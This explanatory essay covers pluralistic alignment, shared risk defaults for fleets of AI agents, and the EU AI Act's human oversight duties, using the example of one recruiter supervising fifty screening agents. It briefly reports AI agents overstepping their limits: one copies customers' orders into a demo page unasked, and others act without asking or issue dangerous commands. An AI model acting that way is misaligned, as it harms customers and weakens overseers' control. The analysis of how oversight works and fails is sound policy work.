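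Public input gives more people a say, but the outcome depends on who takes part and how. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach different conclusions when they deliberate together than when they answer alone. They call participation "thin" when the people who give feedback get no share of the benefits, and warn that asking people for their views doesn't help unless somebody listens to them. These projects mostly concern what a chatbot should say. A member of the public may have firm views on abortion or religion but not know what can go wrong when an agent copies a database, so a public panel on agents would need time to learn about the cases first.

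The remaining option is to keep several standards side by side. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one way to do this, in which a reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Raters had made half of the training comparisons under instructions to prefer helpful answers and half under instructions to prefer harmless ones. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer ranked low if it did very badly by either standard, that share fell to 13%. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

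An agent could use such a range to decide when to ask a person, but this would give a veto to whoever objects most. It is also harder to apply different people's standards to actions than to answers. A chatbot can give a religious user and a secular user different advice about grief, but the demonstration page can't both include the customers' orders and leave them out.

### Gabriel's argument for fair principles

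Gabriel holds that the central task is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true morality and program it into machines. He starts from the claim that engineers can't avoid choosing values. If a system learns values from people's behaviour, somebody must still decide whose behaviour it learns from, and what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do. The Borda result is a good example of such a choice, since a developer who trains on pooled comparisons has adopted a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

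Gabriel then argues that no current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Here he relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always hold conflicting views about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel considers a form of domination.

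Gabriel's alternative is to look for principles that people can support for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. People only have to agree about rules for a particular subject, not about morality in general. One candidate is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Gabriel recognises that rights against being harmed are widely accepted but settle few cases, while rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance but have less support.

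Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converged on five principles, including privacy, but differed on how to interpret them. In the case of the copied orders, nearly everyone in the programmer's firm could endorse privacy and still disagree about whether an order history without a name is private. Razeghi's point about interpretation is therefore a serious difficulty for Gabriel's approach but doesn't refute it. A fair process would have to cover who interprets the principles as well as who writes them.

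Gabriel returned to the subject with Geoff Keeling in 2025, in *A Matter of Principle?*, whose subtitle describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. This description is useful for thinking about people missing from the process, such as the customers, who never used the agent or rated its work but have a claim about what happens to their orders.

### One threshold for thousands of agents

Before a firm used agents, a hundred employees might have made different decisions about customer data. Some would have copied the customers' orders, some asked a manager, and some refused. When the firm runs thousands of agents with one default setting for acceptable risk, that setting replaces all of those decisions.

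Suppose that if 1,000 firms were each to decide whether agents may use real orders in demonstrations, 600 would allow it. If an AI company makes the majority's view the default and nobody changes it, all 1,000 firms will allow it, including the 400 that would have refused. The customers of those 400 firms lose a protection that nobody at the firms decided to remove.

A shared default also changes how mistakes are distributed. If each of the 1,000 firms independently has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful rule, about 100 will get it wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they all use one default with the same 10% chance of being wrong, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that no firm is harmed and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. A firm might reasonably prefer the default when people can repair the harm, because the supplier can correct the rule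 everywhere at once. The chance of 1,000 simultaneous failures is much more worrying when the harm is irreversible.

How readily an agent acts without asking depends partly on the model. In Pochampally's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the scenarios in which most of the students would have held back, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A firm that changed suppliers to save money could therefore change its tolerance for risk across every agent it runs. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one small model acted by 52.5 percentage points, though only by 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task itself than when it judged a proposed action.

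In one respect, the ten models were much more alike than the people. When a user hadn't asked for an action, the students' votes to go ahead fell by 28 percentage points, while every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78. The models followed something close to a fixed rule where the students used judgement. That rule is stricter than many people would choose, and it would have protected the customers if the agent had recognised that nobody had asked it to copy the orders. But an agent that treats the copying as part of building the page will go ahead.

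Changing suppliers won't necessarily restore the lost variety, given how similar the 21 models' answers were in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Firms can restore some of it themselves. A firm could keep one strict rule for actions that affect outsiders and let each department set its own limits for actions that affect only its own work. It could also show staff in several departments and a few customers a sample of the decisions made under the default setting. If nearly all of them object to a decision, the firm can correct the setting for every agent. If they still disagree after seeing the same facts, a manager will have to choose, and she can at least record her name and reasons beside the rule.

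## What does the law require of human overseers, and who answers when they fail?

A firm that records a manager's name beside a rule for its agents does so by choice, but the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to assign particular people to oversee their AI systems. This duty applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, either because they are part of a regulated product or because they serve a purpose in one of eight areas, such as recruitment, education or border control. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The programmer's ten coding agents are probably outside these rules, even when one of them is about to delete 4,000 customer accounts.

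Agents that screen job applications are a clearer case. Suppose a recruitment agency runs 50 of them, each screening 12 applications an hour, and makes one recruiter responsible for all 50.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. It can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

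- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The duty on automation bias is weak. The provider has to help people stay aware of the tendency, but doesn't have to reduce or measure it. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a warning on the recruiter's screen may not achieve much either.

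The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default, so a firm that used it for high-risk work would probably have to change that setting.

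A company can't escape these duties by adding a human reviewer or by splitting the work among several agents. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A system that only summarises documents or tidies their format may fall outside the rules (Popescu, *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, 2026). But the draft guidelines treat agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. If one agent summarises CVs and another ranks the applicants, the agency would have to count them together. A firm that builds its own agent to sift CVs can also become a provider, with a provider's duties on top of a deployer's.

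The Act sets a minimum number of people for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

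A second person, like a second AI checker, helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they see the same blurred photograph. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both confirm 4% of them when their errors are unrelated and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the eight areas and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a general duty on training. Companies now have to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, rather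 than ensure it.

A system whose type and model were lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Developers often replace the AI model inside an agent within months, so how long an agent stays exempt could depend on whether a new AI model counts as a significant change.

### One recruiter and fifty agents

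The recruiter's fifty agents process 600 applications an hour, which gives her six seconds to review each. If a careful check takes three minutes, she can check 20 an hour, or one in 30.

The agency could still make a respectable case that it meets every requirement in Article 14. The recruiter knows her field and has taken a course with a session on automation bias. Her screen explains each agent's ranking, and she can reverse any rejection or stop all fifty agents with one button.

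An inspector who objected would have to rely on a few general words. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and that the measures suit the risks, and Article 26 requires "necessary support", which could include more colleagues. I would be surprised if a court found six seconds per applicant effective, but neither article specifies how many systems one person may supervise, how long a check should take, when the overseer should have a break or what share of errors they should catch. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

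The split between provider and deployer makes this harder. A provider might test its screen with one overseer for every five agents and never learn that a customer has given each overseer fifty. It could set a limit in its instructions, but that would make the product less attractive. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to follow instructions clearly obliges deployers to set up complex oversight arrangements. Article 26 could be read more strictly, because it refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions said "no more than ten agents per person", an inspector would at least have a definite limit to enforce.

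Gardhouse and colleagues also object that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. The recruiter's button stops the fifty agents but can't recall the rejection emails they have already sent.

A workload limit could come from outside the two articles. The Act lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better, and it allows collective agreements that do the same (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A union could therefore try to negotiate a maximum number of agents per overseer. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for high-risk systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues expected in the last quarter of 2026. The accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but sets no pass mark, so a pass mark for human reviewers seems unlikely.

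The gap in guidance remained in late November 2026. McClune (2026) complained in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the person in the loop is. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November and discussed AI agents only as a possible topic for future advice.

### The GDPR and Singapore's guidance

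Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

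Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if the recruiter nearly always accepts the agents' rankings, a rejected applicant could argue that the agents made the decision.

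Article 22 therefore deals with the six-second check more directly than the AI Act does, but it covers only significant decisions about individuals. It also requires someone to establish afterwards how much the reviewer influenced the decision. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that a person formally controls.

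Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, choose significant checkpoints that require human approval, and audit whether that oversight remains effective. The AI Act has no equivalent audit.

Singapore's central bank has separate guidance for financial firms. Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, describes it in a Business Times letter, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Under the bank's guidelines, firms should match controls to their risks, and a further framework covers how to authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them to people. Pan supports this approach partly because review is expensive. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service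 agent. Doubling the reviewers' hours there would raise those costs by about 70–75%.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask because they can't reliably judge an algorithm's output or decide when to override it.

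Green argues that the policies do harm as well as failing to help. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will review every result. The promise makes the algorithm seem acceptable without improving it, and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the damage the algorithm does.

His remedy shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. For the fifty screening agents, this would mean testing how many wrongful rejections the recruiter catches at 600 applications an hour, before any real applicant depends on her.

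Experiments with agents support much of Green's diagnosis but don't show that people always fail. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In a small experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, volunteers with the most informative prompts stopped 76% of unsafe requests. How well oversight works seems to depend heavily on its design and on the workload. This strengthens the case for Green's remedy, since nobody can tell from a written policy how well an organisation's oversight will work.

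The remedy has drawbacks, because testing takes time and a public review suits a government agency better than a private recruiter. A fair test would also compare the agents and their overseer with whatever they replace, since tired recruiters reading CVs without AI reject good applicants too.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can become what Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 as a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", which protects the system and its makers. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which quotes her, adds that blaming whoever made the final decision may also distract from repairing the system.

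Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not the overseer, but she can still be blamed. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* observes that if a system causes harm, how closely the person followed the instructions will matter. Suppose the instructions tell the recruiter to consider each application carefully. At 600 applications an hour, she breaks that instruction for about 580 of them, and the agency can truthfully say so when a rejected applicant complains.

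By Sterz and colleagues' account, the overseer isn't morally responsible for errors she had no chance to notice. The manager who assigned her fifty agents made the more important decision. The developer of the underlying model may also bear some responsibility, because the provider needs information from the developer to explain how the system can fail. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's disclosure rules aren't detailed enough for this.

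Regulators can also question developers. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

### What a named person is still good for

Defenders of oversight rules can accept that reviewers miss most errors and still want a named person. Someone who has been treated wrongly needs to be able to appeal to a person with the authority to change the result.

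Handling appeals is also easier than watching for errors. The fifty agents process 4,800 applications in an eight-hour day. Suppose they get 1% of these wrong, which affects 48 applicants, and 12 of those applicants appeal, along with 84 people whose rejections were sound. The recruiter then has 96 cases to review instead of 4,800, and one in eight contains an error instead of one in 100. She can spend five minutes on each, and the applicants can tell her what the agents overlooked. But this would fill her whole day, and the 36 wronged applicants who didn't appeal would get no remedy.

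To appeal, people also need to know that a system judged them, and somebody must be obliged to respond. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, find the rest of the appeal process weak. The Act gives people a right to an explanation and lets anyone complain to an authority, but it doesn't require the authority to investigate or even reply.

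Accountability is a further reason to name someone. In a letter, Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. That supports making someone responsible, but it gives the agency little reason to choose the recruiter. If the agency instead named the manager who decides how many agents each person supervises, the person answering for failures could also prevent them.

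### Proposals to measure oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The recruitment agency would pass the checklist. Spatola wants public bodies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it, to monitor overreliance once the system is in use, and to make sure staff can override it in practice as well as on paper.

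Limits on workload have a precedent in medicine. Like an overseer of agents, a person who examines cervical smears is looking for something rare among many harmless cases. US federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 cytology slides, such as these smears, in 24 hours, and forbid laboratories to treat that maximum as a target. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the smears that their staff judged normal.

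| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection tests with planted errors | How many known errors a reviewer catches | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Airport security, and Anthropic in its experiment with testers |
| Workload limits | Whether people have time to check carefully | Whether they do so | US cytology laboratories |
| Reports of override rates | How often reviewers change a result | Whether the changes were right | Anthropic, which has published approval rates for Claude Code |

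A detection test gives the most direct evidence. If the recruiter caught 80 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. She has to be tested at her normal workload, since a good result with five agents would be weak evidence of how well she oversees fifty.

Override rates are the easiest to report, but they have the same weakness as approval rates. If the recruiter's employer sets a target of 3%, she can meet it without reading anything. The figure would be more useful if a second person rechecked samples of the results she changed and the results she left alone. Pan similarly asks for evidence of where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay.

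Few rules require checks on whether human oversight works. Singapore's framework recommends audits but doesn't require them. Spatola reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are strengthening their rules on AI in government with inventories, impact assessments and human review. He warns that lawmakers may assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require organisations to test whether overseers detect errors or to publish how often they override the system.

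Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, including those that assess people's credit, must complete an assessment describing how they implement human oversight before they use a high-risk system. A private recruitment agency would usually be exempt, but a public employer with the same fifty agents would not. The Commission is accepting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and could add a question about how many decisions each overseer must check per hour.
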